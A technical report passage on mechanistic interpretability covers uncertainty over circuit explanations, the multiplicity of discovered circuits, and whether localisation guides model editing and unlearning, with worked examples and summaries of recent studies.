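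Krasnovsky's score rates one circuit that somebody has already chosen. It is not a posterior, since the scores of rival circuits need not add up to 1. Krasnovsky leaves validation on language models to later work and offers only a simulation with six nodes. The score falls as noise increases in the simulation, partly because the added noise also makes the circuit's two branches less alike.

Even without noise, the definitions can lower the score of a circuit that works correctly. If a node adds two inputs that both equal 1, its value is 2, but each edge alone predicts 1, so C is 0.45 and the score drops by 31%. E causes a similar problem in serial circuits. In a chain of two nodes that each copy a number perfectly, the parts together transmit twice as much information as the whole, so the circuit scores zero. The simulation avoids this by treating two whole branches as the parts. The score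 may still predict errors in practice, but these cases make it a poor measure of confidence in an additive or serial circuit.

#### A weighted mixture of readable hypotheses

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, come closer to a distribution over explanations. They trained transformers to imitate Bayesian models of how people learn concepts, then fine-tuned them on people's actual answers. To see what had changed, they approximated each network's predictions with a mixture of rules:

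P(network answers "yes" to x) ≈ (1 − γ) × (total weight of the rules that say "yes" to x) + γ × 0.5

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and γ absorbs noise. The fitting procedure first discards rules that make identical predictions. It then minimises the mismatch with the network plus a small penalty on the entropy of the weights, so that a few rules receive most of the weight.

In one task, the network takes a few numbers that a hidden program produced and predicts which others the program might produce. After 8, 80 and 48, the mixture gives 0.26 to "multiples of 8", 0.24 to "ending in 8" and 0.17 to "even numbers". The original Bayesian model gives a posterior of 0.89 to "multiples of 8" and zero to "ending in 8", since 80 does not end in 8. The mixture's weights therefore describe how the fine-tuned network behaves, not how well the rules explain the three numbers.

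Lake and colleagues tested the method on a network that had not been fine-tuned, using examples generated from known rules. The true rule received the largest weight in 97.1% of cases for mathematical rules but in only 1.9% for intervals such as "from 20 to 45". They kept only mathematical examples for which the Bayesian model found the exact rule, which raised the first figure. They expected the second to be low because so many intervals are nearly identical. Circuits for a language task may resemble the intervals more than the mathematical rules, since two circuits can differ by one edge out of a thousand.

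The mixture is also fitted only to the network's outputs, so it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers by different steps. A network that follows a single unlisted rule could look like a blend of several listed ones. The entropy penalty discourages uncertainty, whereas variational inference rewards it, so the weights may be more concentrated than the evidence justifies. Fitting the weights to the results of interventions instead would help distinguish mechanisms with the same outputs, but it would not solve the problems caused by unlisted rules or the entropy penalty.

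### Arbitrary priors

One objection to posteriors is that their priors are arbitrary. For "only b", "only c" and "either", suppose the description of a hypothesis consists of component names and the word "or". "Only b" and "only c" then take one symbol each, and "either" takes three. The cost of a symbol is a free choice, and it affects the answer:

| Prior | Posterior of "either" after one removal of each | After two removals of each |
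|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| One bit per symbol | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Two bits per symbol | 0.37 | 0.92 |

The behaviour survives every removal in the table, and the errors are independent. As evidence grows, the priors matter less. This answers the objection for hypotheses that make different predictions, but not for "either" and "backup", which make the same ones. A report can avoid most of the dispute over priors by publishing the likelihoods, so that readers can apply their own priors, and by giving indistinguishable hypotheses one combined probability.

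### A true mechanism outside the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses even if none is true. Suppose the two listed hypotheses are that only b produces the behaviour and that only c does, when in fact either component is enough. Researchers remove each component ten times. The behaviour survives all ten removals of b and eight of the ten removals of c, and the two failures are noise. The posterior probability that only c produces the behaviour is then 99.999%.

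The data clearly conflict with "only c", which predicts that the behaviour should survive only about 5% of the removals of c, but it survived 80% of them. Checking how well the leading hypothesis predicts the results would expose the problem, as would including a catch-all hypothesis that gives every result a 50% chance. Even with a prior of 1%, the catch-all would end up with 99.9% of the probability.

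Such omissions are likely in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that standard discovery methods assume one mechanism per task and cannot return more than one. A list built from their output would leave out the possibility that a model uses b for some prompts and c for others.

### False precision

Even with a complete list of hypotheses, a posterior can be more exact than its inputs justify. The 0.90 for "either" becomes 0.98 if the error rate is 1% and 0.67 if it is 20%. Repeating the test can exaggerate the certainty further. Ten independent survivals without b favour "either" over "only b" by 19¹⁰ to 1, or about six trillion to 1. But if the 5% is the chance that self-repair hides b's role on every trial, repeating the test adds no evidence and the odds stay at 19 to 1. A different kind of ablation would then provide more evidence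 than another thousand prompts, provided that self-repair does not affect both kinds of ablation in the same way.

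## Making predictions from several explanations

Suppose a network completes "John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and every test prompt has the names in this order. Three explanations fit all the tests: the network picks the name that occurs once, the name other than the latest one, or the second name in the sentence. For the new prompt "Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", the first two explanations predict "Mary" and the third predicts "John".

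The first three rows of the table give an invented probability of "Mary" under each explanation. The last three rows give the results of three rules for predicting from the whole set.

| | Weight | Familiar order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the name that occurs once | 0.5 | 96% | 94% |
| Picks the name other than the latest | 0.3 | 95% | 90% |
| Picks the second name | 0.2 | 97% | 4% |
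| Rule: assert only what every member implies | | "Mary" | No choice between the names |
| Rule: report the range | | 95% to 97% | 4% to 94% |
| Rule: average with weights | | 95.9% | 74.8% |

The unanimity rule still allows the weaker prediction that the answer to the new prompt will be one of the two names. The average needs weights, such as posterior probabilities, and is easy to misread as the share of prompts in the new order on which the network will answer "Mary". If one of the three explanations is right, that share will be at least 90% or about 4%, not about 75%.

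Adding an explanation to the set can widen the range or remove unanimous claims, but it can't narrow the range or add unanimous claims. An incomplete search can therefore make the results of both rules look more definite than they should. The average stays inside the range, but near-copies of an explanation can distort it. If a search returned three circuits that pick the second name and one for each of the other explanations, equal weights would give "Mary" only 39%. Sorting circuits into equivalence classes before averaging prevents this.

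*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares other ways to get one prediction from a set of models: a majority vote, the model that did best on validation data, and a model drawn at random for each input. On the new prompt, a majority vote gives "Mary", but the best single explanation gives "John", because the second-name explanation fits the familiar prompts best, by one percentage point. None of these methods changes how much the members of the set disagree, so a report should give the disagreement alongside the prediction.

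Members can disagree on familiar inputs too. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that models with similar average error can give different predictions on individual inputs. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of inputs could disagree on up to 10% of inputs. That bound applies only to inputs like those used to measure the error.

### How analytic choices change a claim

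*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* notes that a Rashomon set can also represent the models that analysts might have produced if they had made other choices about data processing or analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Pravin Mahale measured how much such choices change what an analyst would report about a circuit. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst using the same tool would have written something incompatible.

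Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 |
| Ablation | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt, for the five ablations that use one | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

These make 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 specifications produced a claim. Mahale fixed the rule and the rest of the analysis plan before the main run.

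The rule rejected 78% of specifications that used sufficiency as the metric but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. Sufficiency usually measures how well a circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness usually measures how much damage removing it does. Many of the survivors may therefore not be passing circuits in the sense of this report.

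A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement. The main version states whether early, middle or late layers dominate the circuit and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications give different statements:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Layers and size, any two specifications | 73.2% |
| Layers and size, same seed | 73.1% |
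| Layers and size, same ablation | 70.1% |
| Layers and size, same metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only, any two specifications | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

With nine possible statements, the flip rate could be at most about 89%. The two most common statements, "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), contradict each other. Mahale also wrote statements about which part of the input matters, for people affected by a decision. The simplest version of these has only two possible values and still flips 39.5% of the time.

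Circuit size explains much of the instability, since the circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000. Among pairs of circuits of the same size, the statement about layers and size flips for 27.5%. This figure understates the instability among smaller circuits, because the statement is the same for every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges. Without those circuits, the published counts imply a rate of about 45%.

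Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits give more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size, so the search finds something that random selection does not. From 500 to 2,000 edges, their statements are less consistent than those from random circuits. This is weak evidence against the search, because a random selection of 1,000 edges touches every component in the model and so always yields the same statement.

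Under the unanimity rule, these results support no claim about which layers matter, and the range runs from early to late. Equal weights give 47.9% to early layers, 43.6% to late and 8.5% to middle. These shares depend on which options Mahale included and which specifications the threshold rule discarded, so they are not probabilities. Mahale also proposes a weaker unanimity rule, under which a provider may file a statement only if a large enough share of specifications produce it. The most lenient version requires 80%, but the most common statement comes from only 41.1% of specifications.

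### Comparison with the frequency-band study

Statements about layers could flip even if all the circuits did the same computation. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study of copying common and rare words, reached the opposite conclusion about its own circuits.

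| | *Explanation Multiplicity* | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Tasks | IOI | Copying; subject–verb agreement |
| Search | Edge attribution patching and variants | ACDC, mainly |
| What varied | Analytic settings and prompts | Word frequency and prompts |
| Circuit sizes | 10 to 10,000 edges | Similar within each model |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 88% to 96% on average for copying, in models above 70M |
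| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | Almost 0% for copying; 50% for agreement |
| Edge overlap | Median 0.04 | 0.37 to 0.56 between bands for copying, in models above 70M |
| Tests of sameness | Right and wrong answers | Transfer, state swaps, right and wrong answers |

The software is unlikely to explain the difference, since both studies used the same library, AutoCircuit. The quality of the circuits is a more likely explanation. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes is barely above chance. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, but this is not evidence of two mechanisms. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the copying accuracy of the four larger models. Their conclusion might have been different if they had relied on EAP-IG.

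Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap. A ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an edge overlap of 0.001, although the two do not conflict.

Neither point explains why kappa stays below 0.05 even for Mahale's most accurate circuits. The circuits may really fail on different prompts, or the comparison may have mismatched their answers. Each seed selects different prompts, and the paper does not state whether it compared every pair of circuits on the same ones. If it paired answers to different prompts by their position in each list, kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits compute.

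Mahale took the agreement measures from the frequency-band study, where kappa shows a suspicious pattern. It is near zero for circuits from the same band, which come from draws with different test prompts, and higher for circuits from different bands. Yet same-band circuits keep 99% to 102% of their accuracy when tested on each other's prompts. If the kappas are correct, same-band circuits succeed about equally often but not on the same prompts, and someone predicting a model's answer to a particular prompt needs to know where each circuit fails.

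The two studies therefore do not conflict on kappa. They differ mainly because only Bayat Makou and colleagues tested transfer and swapped states. Running the transfer test on Mahale's more accurate circuits, with one shared set of prompts, would show whether the disagreement is real. Mahale had registered but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M, which would give the two studies a model in common.

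### Neuron groups that can replace each other

Yavuz examined alternatives on a smaller scale, testing all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons for each question. The main experiment used two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the values of 12 selected neurons into its run on the full question. The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

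| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that the 12 neurons flip | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions that 12 random neurons flip | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group is rarely necessary, and alternatives are more common when the model's confidence is low. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, defined as the right answer's score minus the intermediate answer's. Non-overlapping alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, so this finding is exploratory. The margin also varies with the model and the question, and either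 could be the real cause of this difference.

Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. Flipping an answer with a margin of 2 takes five neurons, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. Flipping an answer with a margin of 4 takes nine, so any two sets that flip it must overlap. The neurons are equally redundant in both cases. In Yavuz's data, adding up the effects of single neurons predicts the effects of subsets fairly well, so the number of alternatives partly measures how close the answer was to flipping.

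The choice of ablation can lead to a wrong prediction about what neurons carry. In the capital-city experiment described earlier, zeroing 12 neurons weakened the model's preference for the right answer, but resampling them from other capital questions barely did. The neurons seem to supply a constant that the model needs for any answer, since their values typically differ by only 0.12 from one question to the next, compared with a typical size of 2.5. Someone who had only zeroed them might instead infer that they carry the name of the capital, especially as zeroing random neurons had almost no effect and zeroing the same 12 cut the preference by 24% on ten new questions.

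Zeroing and resampling sometimes agree. For neurons that Yavuz selected by zeroing on the two-step questions, zeroing lowered Qwen3-1.7B's margin by 1.31 times its original size, and replacing their values with those from another question lowered it by 1.37 times. Those neurons respond to the content of the question. But in the Simba experiment, replacing the neurons' values with those from unrelated questions also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so part of the flip has nothing to do with Simba.

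The findings transfer well to rewordings of the same question. If one subset has a larger effect than another on the original wording, it usually does on a new wording too, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Some of this correlation is expected, because larger subsets tend to have larger effects on any wording. The findings transfer poorly to other questions. The same neurons lower the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its size on their own question, but by only 0.09 to 0.18 times on others, even with values from the matching first step. The capital-city neurons transferred more widely, but only because their contribution was generic.

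The two-step results come from at most 11 questions per model, and the capital-city results come from 20 questions in one model. No model had more than 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz intervened only at the last word of the prompt, and the alternatives are limited to the 12 selected neurons.

### Does disagreement show where predictions will fail?

When two explanations predict different answers to the same prompt, at least one of them is wrong. If a share v of the explanations in a set predict "Mary" and the rest predict "John", the share that are wrong is at least the smaller of v and 1 − v. This lower bound is zero when all the explanations agree, but they could still all be making the same mistake.

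It is less clear whether the combined prediction, such as the majority's, is wrong more often where members disagree. Research on ordinary predictive models often assumes something similar. For example, *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses disagreement among near-optimal models to choose which data points to label next. This is a reasonable way to choose where to test, but it does not show that the amount of disagreement predicts the error rate for circuits.

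The frequency-band study provides some indirect evidence. In its four larger models, whenever one circuit got a prompt wrong, at least one other got it right. In Pythia-70M, every circuit failed on the same 168 prompts, where disagreement would have given no warning. However, these results compare the circuits' answers with the correct word, not with the model's answer. Pythia-70M gets only about half the prompts right, so the circuits may have correctly predicted its mistakes.

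A direct test would use a new type of prompt, sort the prompts by how evenly the members split, and check how often the majority matches the full network at each level of disagreement. It should also compare disagreement with the network's margin. Yavuz's results suggest that there are more alternative explanations when the margin is small, so disagreement may add no information beyond the margin, which a single run of the network gives.

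Low disagreement can also result from a narrow search. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) examined models that predict what type of cell an immature cell will become. The models conflicted on 3.8% of cells across 24 variants of one algorithm, and on 17.3% across 24 variants drawn from two algorithms. Samples of eight models gave rates from 0.7% to 20.3%, so two analysts who each ran eight models could report rates that differ by a factor of almost thirty. For circuits, 20 seeds of one search method may similarly reveal less disagreement than a few runs of several methods, provided that every candidate passes the same final test.

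### When a set is too wide

A set is too wide for a question if its prediction is no better than one made without any explanation. The range of 4% to 94% for the new name order is nearly too wide, since anyone who knows the task could guess that the answer will be one of the two names. The same set is narrow enough for the familiar order, so whether a set is too wide depends on the question.

Agreement among explanations can be just as uninformative. All of Mahale's circuits with 5,000 or more edges lead to the same statement, but so do random circuits of that size. A statement that follows from every circuit is therefore worth reporting only if random circuits of the same size would often contradict it.

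Raising the pass mark may reduce the disagreement within a set, but only if the members that cause it are also the less faithful ones. In the names example, the second-name explanation fits the familiar prompts best, so a stricter test on those prompts would remove the other two first. It is more useful to make a conditional prediction, that the network will answer "Mary" unless it goes by position. Running one prompt in the new order would then be a better check of whether it goes by position than any further testing on the old order. If the network answers "Mary", the weight of the second-name explanation falls from 0.20 to about 0.01, and the average prediction for the next prompt in that order rises from 75% to 92%.

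## Editing a network when several circuits pass

In the four-component network, an engineer who knows only the circuit {a,b} might delete b to end the behaviour, but {a,c} would keep it going. To end it, the engineer has to delete either a or both b and c. The better choice depends on what else the components do. If a also supports ten other tasks, deleting b and c may do less harm.

### Choosing targets as a hitting set

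A hitting set for a list of circuits is a group of components that includes at least one member of every circuit on the list. Give each component v a cost w_v for its side effects, such as the percentage points of accuracy that other tasks lose when someone deletes v alone. The cheapest edit is the set T that solves

minimise Σ w_v over the components v in T, subject to T ∩ Cᵢ ≠ ∅ for every known circuit Cᵢ

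If the list contains every minimal circuit, the hitting sets are the same as the blocking sets described earlier.

Suppose a search of another network has found four minimal circuits: {f,g}, {f,h,j}, {g,k} and {h,k}. The penalties for deleting components are 6 for f, 2 for g, 4 for h, 1 for j and 2 for k. An edit that keeps g must delete both f and k to hit {f,g} and {g,k}. Deleting f and k also hits the other two circuits, for a total penalty of 8. An edit that deletes g must also hit {f,h,j} and {h,k}. Deleting h as well brings the total to 6, while deleting j and k instead brings it to 5. The edit with the lowest penalty is therefore {g,j,k}, although it deletes three components and the other two edits delete only two each.

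Now suppose the search missed a fifth circuit, {h,m}, where m costs 5:

| Edit | Cost | Hits the four known circuits | Hits {h,m} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {g,j,k} | 5 | Yes | No |
| {g,h} | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| {f,k} | 8 | Yes | No |

The edit that seemed least damaging fails, and {g,h} is the right choice. Adding h to the failed edit would also work, but deleting j and k would then do needless damage. Each extra circuit adds a constraint, so an incomplete list of circuits can make the minimum damage look too low but never too high.

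Real lists have this problem. All 20 sparse IOI circuits share three edges, but deleting one of them, e₁, barely affects GPT-2 small. The circuits may also not be minimal, so a circuit may still work after an edit deletes one of its edges. Measuring each deletion separately can also underestimate the damage to other tasks, because when two components back each other up, deleting either one alone does little harm. It is therefore worth measuring the combined damage from the deletions in each of the few edits that look least harmful.

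*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation. It finds one circuit for the data a model should forget and another for a task it should keep, identifies the AND and OR gates in each, and converts both circuits to logical formulas. A solver then looks for values (1 for "keep", 0 for "edit") that switch the first circuit off and leave the second on. In the toy network, for example, if the task to keep needs a, the only solution is to edit b and c. If it needs both a and b, there is no solution. *CLUE* trains neurons with such conflicting requirements separately, to balance forgetting against keeping. It reports better forgetting and retention than earlier localisation methods on three unlearning tasks. But the formula starts from a single circuit for the data to forget, so it omits any route that the circuit search missed.

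### Removing a behaviour and changing one

Suppose two routes each add 3 to a model's score for the answer "Spain". Deleting one route lowers the score from 6 to 3, but the model still answers "Spain". If an edit at a single site instead adds 10 to the score for "Sweden" and leaves both routes intact, the model answers "Sweden", because 10 is greater than 6. Editing one site may therefore be enough to change or add a behaviour, provided that the site has enough influence on the output for all the relevant prompts.

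Training can also suppress a behaviour without removing it. A model trained to stop answering "Spain" may just acquire a component that subtracts 10 from that answer's score. The answer disappears, but it can return if later training weakens the new component or if a differently worded prompt fails to activate it. Someone who needs the behaviour to stay gone has to block every path in the network that can produce it.

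### Does localisation show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and located each one by causal tracing. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject of the sentence, restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The researchers then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP layer, and repeated this at nine different layers.

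The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The increase was small partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little left for tracing to explain. The other versions of the experiment are more informative. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute, as in the "Sweden" example.

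Some layers are still better than others. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for every fact in three models and five datasets. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The single layer usually came within three percentage points. The gap was widest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies:

| Layer edited | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
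|---|---|---|
| Best for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

Datta and colleagues chose the single layer using the test data, so the comparison slightly overstates how well editing that layer works. Even so, trying edits on sample facts seems a better way to choose a layer than tracing where the model stores those facts.

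The choice of layers to edit matters less in some settings. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited a model that handles images and text, and reports success rates of 94.8% for the last three layers, 95.2% for layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. Edits to layers chosen for each input carried over slightly less well to related inputs than edits to layers chosen by causal tracing (91.1% compared with 93.3%).

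In other settings, no single layer is best for most facts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) measured the mismatch between an English edit and the change needed in another language, using 82 facts in Llama-3.1-8B. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and the most common one was best for only 27 facts. Yet choosing the best layer for every fact reduced the mismatch only from 0.895 to 0.801, so most of the mismatch had causes other than the choice of layer.

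### Does removed knowledge come back?

Studies of unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen data, test removal more directly. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two language models facts about fictitious authors and controlled where the models stored the facts they would later have to forget. While the models learned those facts, training could change only a random 10% of the value vectors, which MLP layers combine to produce their outputs. The researchers then ran unlearning on either those vectors or a different random 10%.

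The two regions gave statistically indistinguishable results for all four unlearning methods in both models (every p-value was above 0.3). The average gap in the score for the trade-off between forgetting and retaining was at most 0.018. Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning can work in several alternative regions. Five random seeds per condition are too few to establish equivalence, but the gaps are small. The bigger limitation is that the tests mainly measured the models' outputs, so a method that hid the knowledge would score as well as one that deleted it.

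*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether the knowledge returns. The researchers planted personal details of invented people in known weights of two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. Three existing unlearning methods hardly distinguished these weights from the rest. A weight that held the details had a 50% to 52% chance of scoring as more altered than one that didn't. An "oracle" that could change only the weights holding the details scored about 91%.

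They then retrained each model on other personal data and asked it up to 200 times for each of 100 forgotten people's details. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than SimNPO, the strongest existing method, on phone and driver's licence numbers. In the larger model, however, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5.

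The oracle and SimNPO also had different training objectives, so this does not show that location made the difference. Boglioni and colleagues did not run the oracle's objective on a random set of weights. Lee and colleagues had that control but did not retrain their models to see whether the facts came back. The two studies are therefore compatible, since location may matter little for suppressing an answer but more for keeping it suppressed. Running both tests on the same models would help settle this.

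Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, come closer by using the same training method at different sites. In three models, they changed the sport that the model associates with 16 or 64 athletes. One version trained components chosen by causal tracing. Another trained the same number of parameters in the "fact lookup" layers, where information about an athlete's sport builds up. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits at the causal-tracing sites, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers.

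Guo and colleagues argue that tracing tends to find components that extract the answer for one kind of prompt, whereas the lookup layers supply the information for every kind. On this account, the lookup layers resemble *a* in the toy network, and the extraction components resemble *b*. After edits at the tracing sites, simple classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, which supports this account. The relearning result comes from only one task, though, because the facts in the other tasks were too easy or too hard to relearn wherever the edit was made.

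Two other studies also find that unlearning hides knowledge more than it deletes it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning tends to create neurons that suppress an answer while leaving the original neurons intact. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) finds that existing methods barely change the vectors that encode a concept, but that directly ablating those vectors removes the knowledge.

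However, a failed edit does not prove that a second circuit exists. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), an unwanted behaviour continued in 88% of cases after the author set four associated features to zero. The author attributes this to redundant circuits, but amplifying the features had no significant effect either, so the features may never have contributed to the behaviour. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) found that examples that are hard to unlearn rely on a wider range of rarely selected edges. Either redundancy or an unstable circuit search would explain this.

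### Different steering vectors, similar circuits

A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, so it is a "one effective site" edit. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. They produced the vectors by three methods, applied them at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and found the circuit that carries each vector's effect to the output.

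The circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in the smaller circuit. This measure gives higher values than the edge overlap used elsewhere in this report. Two circuits of equal size that score 90% on it have an edge overlap of 82%.

The circuits were also largely interchangeable. With the rest of the model held at its unsteered values, the circuit found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10%. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Three dissimilar edits can therefore work through many of the same components, and damaging those components would probably weaken all three. But all three vectors were applied at the same layer, so steering at another layer might use a different circuit.

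### Checking an edit against every candidate

Someone who has a list of passing circuits can check an edit as follows:

1. Before editing, fix the list, the prompts, the ablation, the pass mark and the largest acceptable side effects. Prune each circuit until it is at least locally minimal.
2. For a removal, confirm that the edit includes at least one component of every circuit.
3. Run the whole edited model on new prompts, including rewordings and other formats such as multiple choice.
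4. Run each circuit alone with the edited weights. After a removal, every circuit should fail. After a change, list the circuits that still give the old answer.
5. Search the edited model for new circuits, using more than one method.
6. Retrain the model on half of the removed material and test it on the other half. Do the same after an equally large edit at random sites.
7. Measure the side effects of the complete edit.

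The steps detect different failures. Deleting e₁ from GPT-2 small passes step 2 for the 20 sparse IOI circuits but fails step 3. Deleting v₁ from the XOR network passes step 3 but fails step 4, because {v₂,v₄} still works alone. If later changes to the network disabled v₃ and v₅, the original behaviour would return.

Passing steps 2 to 4 shows that the edited model no longer has the behaviour on the tested prompts, and that none of the known circuits can produce it alone. Evidence about unknown circuits has to come from steps 5 and 6. As an example of step 5, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the circuit for telling living from non-living things, then repeated the search on the remaining edges of four models. The best circuits had a faithfulness near zero. This is good evidence against a compact backup that the same method could find, but weaker evidence against other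 backups, because the search used EAP-IG, which can underrate interchangeable components.
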